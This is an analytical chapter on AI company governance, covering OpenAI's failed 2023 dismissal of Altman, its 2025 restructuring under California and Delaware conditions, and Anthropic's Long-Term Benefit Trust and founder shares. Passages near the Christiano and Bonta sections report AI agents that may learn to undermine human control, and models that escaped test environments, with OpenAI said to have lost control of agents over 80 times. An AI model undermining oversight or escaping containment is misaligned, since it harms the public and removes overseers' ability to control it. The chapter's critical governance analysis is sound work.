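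The theory fits the timing of the share sale, but the chapter explicitly presents its explanation of the board's defeat as speculation. Employees may also have signed because they admired Altman, feared that the company would fall apart, or followed their colleagues. The board had also given them only a one-sentence accusation with no examples. Nearly everyone signed, so the signers must have included some people with few shares, and money can hardly explain every signature. Because the board gave way, nobody found out how many employees would have left.

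The chapter suggests two changes to how AI companies pay employees and raise money. The first is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Whoever measures safety would then control a lot of pay. The incentive is also weak against dangers that may appear many years later, since such shares typically pay out after about three years and few employees would accept a much longer wait. The second is to raise money through debt, for example low-interest loans that convert into shares if the founders abandon the mission, and to use the cash to pay people who would otherwise demand equity. Conversion would reduce everyone else's stake, which gives shareholders a reason to protect the mission. But few lenders accept low returns for a social purpose, and frontier AI costs too much for those few to fund it.

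### Did the check fail?

On the evidence so far, the simplest explanation is that the directors lost because others had the leverage. They reversed their decision within days, mainly because of outside pressure, and nobody has pointed to any new fact about Altman's candour that emerged in that time. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson say on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a board should have the courage to reverse a decision that rested on mistakes, but that it nearly always loses credibility if it reverses mainly because of such pressure.

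However, the directors had given away much of their potential leverage. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. Wade and Bach saw "desperate amateurishness" in the whole affair. Before the announcement, the directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo, prepared a statement with two or three documented examples, spoken to Microsoft, and secured firm promises from the executive they meant to appoint. Some employees who signed the letter might then have waited to hear more.

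The directors had some reason for secrecy. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions disappear, they had to keep them from him until they had voted, and they could not consult widely without alerting him. But they also needed staff and partners, who had not been told beforehand, to accept the decision as soon as they announced it. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile telephoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". A better-prepared board could have reduced this problem by hiring its own lawyers and investigators to check the stories about Altman discreetly. It could also have suspended him during an inquiry instead of dismissing him at once.

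Poor preparation and a lack of leverage therefore both help explain why the dismissal failed. The staff's interest in the share sale and Microsoft's interest in OpenAI would have existed whatever the directors did, and might have defeated even a careful board. But the directors' silence made it much easier for more than 90% of the staff to unite against them. It is unclear how a better-run dismissal would have ended, since there is only one case to judge from.

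Critics go further and argue that the directors misused their power. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter 2026) argues that the directors endangered investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. The best evidence for misuse is the directors' thin investigation and WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason for the dismissal. The merger talks also look bad, because the directors had just removed a chief executive for lack of candour and were discussing, without the staff's knowledge, whether to hand the company to a competitor.

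But the charge of misuse is overstated. WilmerHale accepted that the directors had acted within their discretion. A board can't oversee safety or anything else without reliable information, so it doesn't have to wait for a dangerous release before it acts. Murati, McCauley and Toner have since supported the main complaint under oath. On present evidence, the directors seem to have had a legitimate concern but to have investigated it badly.

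The dismissal also had some lasting effects. It led to an outside review, brought in new directors and kept Altman off the board for almost four months. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count decisions that changed after a challenge, and by that measure the board achieved something. Still, Altman returned to the board at the end of the review, and most of the detailed evidence became public only because Musk sued. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Later boards may also be slower to try to dismiss Altman because they know what happened to the directors who tried before.

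### Whether the directors were rationalizing

The directors were as capable of self-serving reasoning as anyone else. The three independent directors had no shares to protect, which removed one motive, but they had others. Toner's seat was at risk. Sutskever's memo complained that Altman had undermined him and had set Pachocki against him, so he was partly judging a dispute of his own. Murati supplied most of the evidence and became interim chief executive, though she held the post for only two days. Each of them had a reason to find the case against Altman convincing, though this doesn't show that any of them was wrong or insincere.

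The accusation was hard to test because it alleged a pattern of behaviour. A pattern can be real even when no single incident would justify a dismissal, and a dishonest leader may well make sure that none does. But someone who has already made up his mind can also build a pattern from ambiguous incidents. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year before he collected the screenshots, and he "fully believed" what Murati told him.

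Four votes also gave less assurance than they seem to, because the directors' judgements were not fully independent. The memo drew mainly on one executive. McCauley and Toner had formed concerns from their own dealings with Altman, which counts in the directors' favour, but nobody had the task of arguing his side. Such a person could have asked whether anyone had checked that the GPT-4 Turbo review took place.

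The same suspicion applies to those who brought Altman back. Employees who stood to make millions from a share sale and executives at Microsoft could sincerely believe his return was best for humanity. Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his own shares when he changed sides. He still owned a stake in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so his testimony deserves some caution too.

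By then he had become pessimistic about leaders in general. He expects that whoever is in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that choosing that person will be like choosing between politicians. He thinks it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone like a saint to reach that position. If he is right, a company cannot rely on finding a leader who needs no checks, and it must expect its leader to be good at defeating them.

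### The argument over self-governance

According to Business Insider, Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal in a May 2024 article in *The Economist* and concluded that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, so governments must regulate them. OpenAI's unusual structure strengthens their argument, because if a board with no shareholders and no financial stake could not sustain the dismissal for a week, a board elected by investors would be unlikely to do better.

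Four days later, Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept these claims about events at OpenAI. They cited the WilmerHale review, to which both former directors had contributed, and its finding that safety concerns had not led to the decision.

The reply answers the accusation against Altman better than the argument about governance. Even if the old directors were wrong about him, the staff and Microsoft forced them out before anyone had investigated whether they were right. The same pressure could defeat a board with a much stronger case. But Toner and McCauley had an interest in blaming the structure rather than their own preparation. The board's failure shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive offers little protection if the people who do the work can follow him to another employer, but one attempt by an inexperienced board is not enough to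 show that no company can govern itself.

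## OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions set by attorneys general

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave for Microsoft, but nobody could move the nonprofit's property there. When OpenAI's leaders set out a year later to free the business from the nonprofit's control, they had to deal with two state attorneys general, who could go to court without the staff's cooperation.

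### Why a charity cannot simply drop its purpose

Unlike the owners of a company, a charity's directors cannot change what the organization does, or sell it and keep the money. If they sell a business, they must get a fair price and spend the proceeds on the charity's stated purpose.

A charity's beneficiaries are often too many or too scattered to enforce its purpose themselves. OpenAI's nonprofit is an extreme case, because its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority over OpenAI, because he supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in his state.

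Neither attorney general owes their job to Altman, which makes them more independent than most directors. But they are elected politicians, and Bonta's state profits from OpenAI's growth. Six of the nine opening recitals in his agreement with OpenAI concern the company's ties to California, including its jobs and taxes.

### From the 2024 plan to the recapitalization

In October 2024 investors put new money into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. The money would reportedly become debt unless OpenAI converted its business into a more conventional company. OpenAI's leaders therefore had a strong financial reason to conclude that conversion would serve the mission. Jennings opened her review on 9 October, after news of the plan came out.

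OpenAI published its restructuring plan in December. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". The nonprofit would have kept some shares but had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

In April 2025 two coalitions asked the attorneys general to step in. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on 9 April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign whose organisers include lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep overseeing and controlling the business after all.

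Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the reversal. The letters may have helped, but her review had begun six months before they arrived. Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen asked them to reject a revised plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, and argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

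OpenAI completed the recapitalization, an exchange of the old capped investments for ordinary shares, on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
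| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

Under the new terms, the nonprofit held a stake worth about $130 billion, which made it one of the richest charities in the world. It gave up its claim on profits above the cap, which would have mattered most if AGI had made OpenAI enormously profitable. It also lost the power to keep AGI off the market. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which used to exclude AGI, now include it. As part of the same deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). Commitments of that size make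 any later pause more expensive.

### Who appoints the directors

California's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly identical conditions.

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. Clause 2 of the memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group and "the power and authority" to remove them. The removal power is not exclusive, because OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

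The Foundation's own shares make such a vote hard to win. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation, with 26 per cent, opposes a removal, the other shareholders need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or 90 per cent of their votes. If new share issues diluted the Foundation to 15 per cent, the other shareholders would need 78 per cent of their votes. In either case, the Foundation could appoint a like-minded replacement.

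The Foundation now has less direct power over the chief executive than the old board had. If OpenAI Group's directors opposed dismissing him, the Foundation would first have to replace enough of them.

Clause 7 also requires the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group changes its mission, sells most of its assets or creates new shares that vote on directors. All of this lasts only "[s]o long as the NFP [the nonprofit] holds Class N Common Stock." The Foundation's board can give up that stock, and its control with it, subject to notice rules and the board's duty to the mission.

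### What directors may weigh on safety

Directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance shareholders' interests against its purpose. Clause 8 removes that duty for "safety and security issues", on which OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's sixth condition uses almost the same words. If the finance chief objects that a safety delay would hurt quarterly results, the directors have a legal duty to disregard that objection.

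But the clause would not have stopped the imaginary chief executive who cut a safety test from twelve weeks to four. He never mentioned shareholders and instead appealed to the mission, arguing that humanity would be safer if his company arrived first. The clause keeps shareholders' interests out of the discussion but doesn't remove the motive he would find hardest to notice in himself.

The OpenAI Foundation gains the right to extra shares if OpenAI Group's share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, or about 17 per cent a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could bias the Foundation's safety committee towards speed. A director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation will do more good, and so see financial gain as part of the mission.

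It is also unclear which decisions the clause covers. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. A contract committing the company to a launch date could greatly affect safety, yet directors might treat it as ordinary business.

Clauses 9 to 11 of the memorandum give the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety. The committee can require changes, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum defines the committee's other powers by referring to a September 2024 board document, which OpenAI had not published two years later.

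### Promises about the mission

Clause 4 requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. Few companies have promised anything like this. The promise contradicts the belief that only one's own company can be trusted, which the argument for racing relies on heavily.

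But as Not For Private Gain points out, the promise would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. In Elster's terms, it is a vow rather than an external constraint. OpenAI's leaders would also decide for themselves whether a rival was value-aligned, and they have a strong incentive to decide that it isn't.

Critics have paid more attention to the omission of "safely" from a later version of the mission statement. An older version, in the nonprofit's tax filings, referred to AI that would "safely" benefit humanity. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October 2026 to mark a year since the agreement, says OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from its mission.

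Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the restructuring, rated OpenAI compliant on this point in its own review a month earlier. Clause 3 fixes the mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation", so a shorter summary elsewhere does not change the directors' duty. Jennings's office describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

OpenAI therefore has the better argument on the narrow legal question. The mission's wording still matters somewhat, because under clause 8 directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety. If the mission they have in mind mentions benefit but not safety, they will find it easier to treat a risky release as a benefit that humanity should not have to wait for.

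### Notice and remedies

Clause 19 requires the Foundation to give Bonta "at least 21 days’ prior written notice" before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens its Class N shares in some other way
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

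Delaware's notice condition covers the first three. Bonta can hire experts to study such a proposal at the Foundation's expense, but he cannot veto it. If he objects and the Foundation goes ahead, he has to persuade a judge to stop it.

The memorandum sets no fine for breaking its terms. Clause 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and clause 27 prevents either side from ending the agreement alone. Bonta also reserves all his other powers, so he could still sue under charity law. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helps run Not For Private Gain, argued in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the agreements give the attorneys general "additional hooks". They can now point to a specific promise, whereas before they could act only on general breaches of duty.

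The attorneys general also need to know what OpenAI is doing. Clause 18 lets them meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff of OpenAI Group every quarter, and clause 17 requires a public report on the mission at least once a year. Outsiders know much less. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and could confirm that OpenAI had kept five. It presumed compliance with eight more because it saw no sign to the contrary, and listed three as possible breaches. The rest were partly met, unclear or not yet due. The absence of a certain violation is notable because these critics were looking for one, but they could verify only a quarter of the commitments.

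### Two directors out of eleven

When the recapitalization closed, every director of the Foundation also sat on the board of OpenAI Group except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee. The Foundation's board could appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors, so almost all the people holding that power were OpenAI Group directors themselves. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. By May 2026, Kolter had testified that his committee had formally asked for two delays, which is some evidence against Weissman's claim.

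The attorneys general required directors who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group to attend yearly training on their separate duties. They also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 the Foundation added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also joined OpenAI Group's board. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board only.

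The memorandum calls for one "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean that an existing member must leave the other board. On a more lenient reading, OpenAI could comply by adding a new director, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano satisfies the clause. It grades OpenAI as having "[m]et the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", and suggests that his appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack.

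In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that AI systems could soon automate AI research, which might produce more progress in algorithms in six months than the field has made in almost a decade. He also worries that AI agents, which developers train to get as much reward as they can, may learn to undermine human control to get it. He puts the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and stresses that these are subjective estimates. He does not think the industry, "including OpenAI", is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it "rises to the occasion".

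Christiano would be an unlikely choice for a leader who wanted flattery. He says that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asks people to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and by that standard his presence on the board proves nothing by itself.

His influence depends partly on how other directors vote. The Foundation's board now has eleven members, and all but he and Kolter also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The two need four of those nine to join them for a majority, and the nine can outvote them on anything. The memorandum gives neither man a fixed term or any protection against removal. OpenAI must notify Bonta before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, but not before it changes the committee's members.

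Some of the nine also have business interests that could influence them even if they hold no OpenAI shares. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held Cerebras shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Vélez and Vince each run a business that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. Clause 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets OpenAI Group's board decide who qualifies, so the directors judge their own independence.

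Testifying in Musk's lawsuit, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that the chair has forgotten the Foundation's duty to oversee safety. But the lawyer had asked him about staff for safety research, so he may only have meant that OpenAI Group does the technical work. The Foundation's staffing is stronger evidence. By September 2026 it had hired people to run its grants, but there was no public sign that it had hired anyone to help its part-time directors supervise the business.

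### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued as a private citizen to enforce the nonprofit's purpose. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He demanded $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late. Under the verdict form, that finding ended the jury's deliberations, so it never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its finding two days later. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, warns against reading the result as a judicial endorsement of OpenAI's change into a commercial company.

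Musk's side said it planned to appeal. A party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over, and his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition were still pending. On 19 May his lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. By mid-August the judge had not granted one, Musk had not appealed, and a mediator was trying to settle the entire dispute.

OpenAI won the case because the plaintiff had waited too long to sue. The verdict therefore does not settle whether the 2019 structure or the 2025 one honours the charity's purpose, whether the directors are independent enough, or what an attorney general could prove in a lawsuit. The case does show the weakness of relying on private plaintiffs, since few people have both the standing and the money to sue, and the one who did was a competitor.

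### California goes to court

Bonta accepted the restructuring and said his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack.

In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He adds that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blames a company culture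 that puts "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety and accountability.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has yet assessed either side's claims.

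Bonta comes very close to alleging a breach of clause 8, which forbids directors to put profit before the mission on safety matters. But he bases his claims on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not charity law. He may have thought these claims would be easier to prove. To show a breach of clause 8, he would have to establish what the directors had in mind, whereas a nuisance claim depends mainly on the danger itself. The unfair competition law also allows civil penalties.

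The suit also tests how much the attorney general can find out. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, quarterly meetings with senior staff have not given him what he needs, and his formal authority over the charity exceeds his real authority, much as the old board's did in 2023. Unlike that board, he can ask a judge to force OpenAI to hand over the evidence.

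To show how serious the danger is, the complaint quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It attributes the warning to current and former OpenAI employees, but the words match Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board. A director can thus help an outside enforcer by stating his concerns in public, even if his colleagues outvote him.

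### A stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Days later, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection, Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings with companies he has a stake in. According to press reports in September, the listing would take place in 2027 or sooner.

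A listing need not break any of the conditions, because the Foundation can keep its Class N shares while OpenAI Group sells ordinary shares to the public. But new shares would dilute the Foundation's 26 per cent, and many outside shareholders would have reason to press for more say over directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. As of September, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to OpenAI Group's charter since the restructuring, and of no step that would have required the 21 days' notice.

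If OpenAI Group's directors ask for looser terms, the Foundation's board would have to agree first, and those same directors would hold nine of the board's eleven votes. The attorneys general would then have about three weeks to decide whether to challenge the change in court.

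## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic began in 2021 as a company and has never had a parent charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission as Jennings and Bonta supervise OpenAI's. Its founders had to design their own check, and in 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, they also gave themselves a special share with just over half the votes on most matters. Whether the trust can restrain the founders depends on what that share lets them do to the trust.

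### The design of 2023

Anthropic justified the trust with an argument about externalities, the harms and benefits of a deal to people who are not party to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public cannot. Anthropic thought AI might create larger externalities than anything before it, and that laws had not yet adapted. In an ordinary company, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests, but the public cannot make them do so. Anthropic therefore wanted to create "a different kind of stockholder", one with no financial stake in the company.

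The lawyers who drafted the arrangement, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its five trustees must see that the company combines profit with its mission. The main terms in 2023 were these:

- The trust held special Class T shares, which elected one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years.
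- Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They served one-year terms and elected their own successors, but had to consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments.
- The trustees received advance notice of certain major decisions and could ask for any information they reasonably needed. The company could refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets.
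- The company, or groups of stockholders with large and long-held stakes, could enforce the trust's terms.

The trustees had no financial interest in Anthropic, which removed an obvious source of bias. Their tenure did less to protect their independence. Madison relied on permanent office to free judges from whoever appointed them, but a trustee needs her colleagues' votes every year, and those colleagues hear the chief executive's views before they fill a seat. The enforcement rule is also odd for a body that exists partly to protect outsiders. Morley and colleagues name nobody who could enforce the trust on the public's behalf.

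Of the first five trustees, one came from RAND, a policy research institute, two came from global health charities, and one ran an organisation in the effective altruism movement. The fifth, Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, was the only one who did technical research on AI safety. In 2026 Mowshowitz still thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

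Anthropic expected the trustees to choose directors, who would make sure that executives had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, so the trust has only indirect influence over any particular release.

The trust's terms could change in three ways. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the terms without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said that the trust was an experiment, and that few people get experiments right the first time.

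### What critics could not check in 2024

Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority had to be. Critics objected in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the company had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The size of the supermajority mattered because, if a few large investors could reach it together, the trustees would have to consider those investors' wishes before every appointment. The clause would hardly constrain the trustees if it required nearly all of several hundred stockholders to agree.

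AI Lab Watch, a blog that had been sceptical of the trust, examined the company's founding legal document in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. It found protections for the Class T shares that looked like a real attempt to give the trustees some independence, but it did not claim to know whether those protections were sufficient.

By late 2025 the certificate reportedly offered two ways to override the trust. One required 85 per cent of the voting stock. The other required approval from 75 per cent of the founders' shares, half of the preferred shares from the first funding round, and 75 per cent of the other voting preferred shares. Holders of just over 15 per cent could block the first route, and the founders could block the second. Google and Amazon, both large investors, hold non-voting shares. The worst fear of 2024, that a few investors could easily get rid of the trust, was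 therefore probably wrong for that period.

The trust was slow to use its power to elect directors. The blog AI Lab Watch expected it to be able to elect three of the five from November 2024. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, has noted that its appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That was still within the four years Anthropic had allowed. But if the blog read the certificate correctly, the trustees could have chosen most of the board about seventeen months earlier.

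### The example of Ben & Jerry's

A trust can fail because its trustees do too little or because they go too far. Fried and Reiter's May 2026 paper, which criticised OpenAI's old board, takes its title from an ice cream company whose investors and guardians fought for years.

The consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The deal left the social mission and the integrity of the brand to an independent board that largely chose its own members, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Several American states then restricted or withdrew their pension funds' investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who could keep selling in the occupied territory. The independent board sued, failed to win an order blocking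 the sale, and settled that December. In 2024 it sued again, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements about Gaza.

Fried and Reiter see a dilemma for any company that appoints mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put the mission above profit. Guardians who answer to nobody may do too little or too much, while those whom investors can remove may yield when the mission becomes expensive. According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter rate Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's role. They do not argue that Anthropic has solved the problem.

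The dilemma is logically sound, but three companies provide little evidence for choosing between its two sides. Only two had seen an open fight between guardians and investors by then, since Anthropic's trustees had no publicly known clash with its investors. The guardians lost both fights. Unilever sold the disputed business over the independent board's objections, and OpenAI's directors backed down within days. These guardians formally answered to nobody, yet they could not make their decisions last. The cases are better evidence that guardians need real authority than that they have too much of it.

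The sample is also skewed toward guardians who acted, since that is why the Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI cases are famous. A guardian who approves everything makes no news, so any list of famous cases would leave out failures by inaction, even if they are more common.

Fried and Reiter also fault the directors for the OpenAI episode. The directors' complaint about Altman's candour was legitimate, though they investigated it badly. If investors had been able to remove them, the directors would only have lost sooner.

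Investors are a reasonable check on guardians when investors bear most of the harm from a mistake, as Unilever's did. A dangerous AI model could harm people who own no shares, and Anthropic built the trust for those people. A failsafe controlled by investors therefore gives the final decision to the group whose influence the trust was supposed to balance. Some failsafe is still necessary, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise go wrong with nobody to stop them, but it would be better if someone who does not profit from a model's release controlled it.

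### The structure at the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company's October prospectus describes five classes of stock and calls the structure "novel".

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
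| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

The trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and the founders cannot vote on those seats. The founders have enough votes to decide general matters, on which the trust has no vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders can together elect every director. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, the prospectus warns ordinary shareholders that they cannot change the result of a general vote if the founders use their share of the votes.

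The weight of the Class F share adjusts at each vote so that it always equals 50.1 per cent, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Anthropic can therefore sell any number of new shares without diluting the founders' control. The seven founders together held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, counting some options, according to Financial Express. Anthropic's public-benefit subsidiary holds about 847 million shares, or slightly under 5 per cent of the total with all share rights included, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At that ratio, the founders' economic stake is roughly a tenth of the company.

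Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and four of the seven can decide ordinary matters, so Amodei needs three allies and the others can outvote him. Some decisions require a higher threshold. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' vote. This rule will matter mainly if someone abstains or an even number of founders remains, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority.

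A founder keeps this vote even after parting with 98 per cent of his or her shares, so Amodei could still cast it with a holding worth about $420 million at the closing price on 20 November. If all seven founders parted with that much, they would own about 0.2 per cent of the company and still cast 50.1 per cent of the votes. They would have much less money at stake in a release, which is good for their judgement, but they would also lose much less than other shareholders from a bad decision.

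If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment and the arrangement ends. It can also end if Founder LLC is dissolved. Until the number of eligible founders falls below three, the votes keep their full weight, so two of three founders could control them if the ordinary majority rule still applied. The trust keeps its own powers after the founders' share is gone.

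At that point the board will also divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once widely used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer can replace only about a third of the directors each year. Many large American companies have since dropped them to give shareholders more say. Anthropic plans to adopt one once its founders can no longer block a buyer themselves.

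### Who can change the trust now

The investors' supermajority clause was the feature Fried and Reiter preferred in May. Six months later Anthropic had a new share structure, and accounts of it do not make clear what happened to the clause. The cover of the October prospectus says that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors, but does not give the exceptions or the votes needed to amend the trust's powers. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending the Class T arrangement, but the outlet does not state them.

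Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the cover page, according to which employees can vote on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". But his conclusion is a commentator's reading of a draft, and it does not establish what share of the employees' votes the founders would need, or whether the two groups together could abolish the trust, suspend its powers or only reverse particular acts.

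If the old clause survived and counts votes as the company counts them on general matters, the founders could now veto the investors' failsafe, because all other shareholders together hold 49.9 per cent of the votes, too few for a supermajority. If the clause counts only ordinary shares, investors could still use it without the founders, but an 85 per cent threshold would require nearly all of them to vote in favour.

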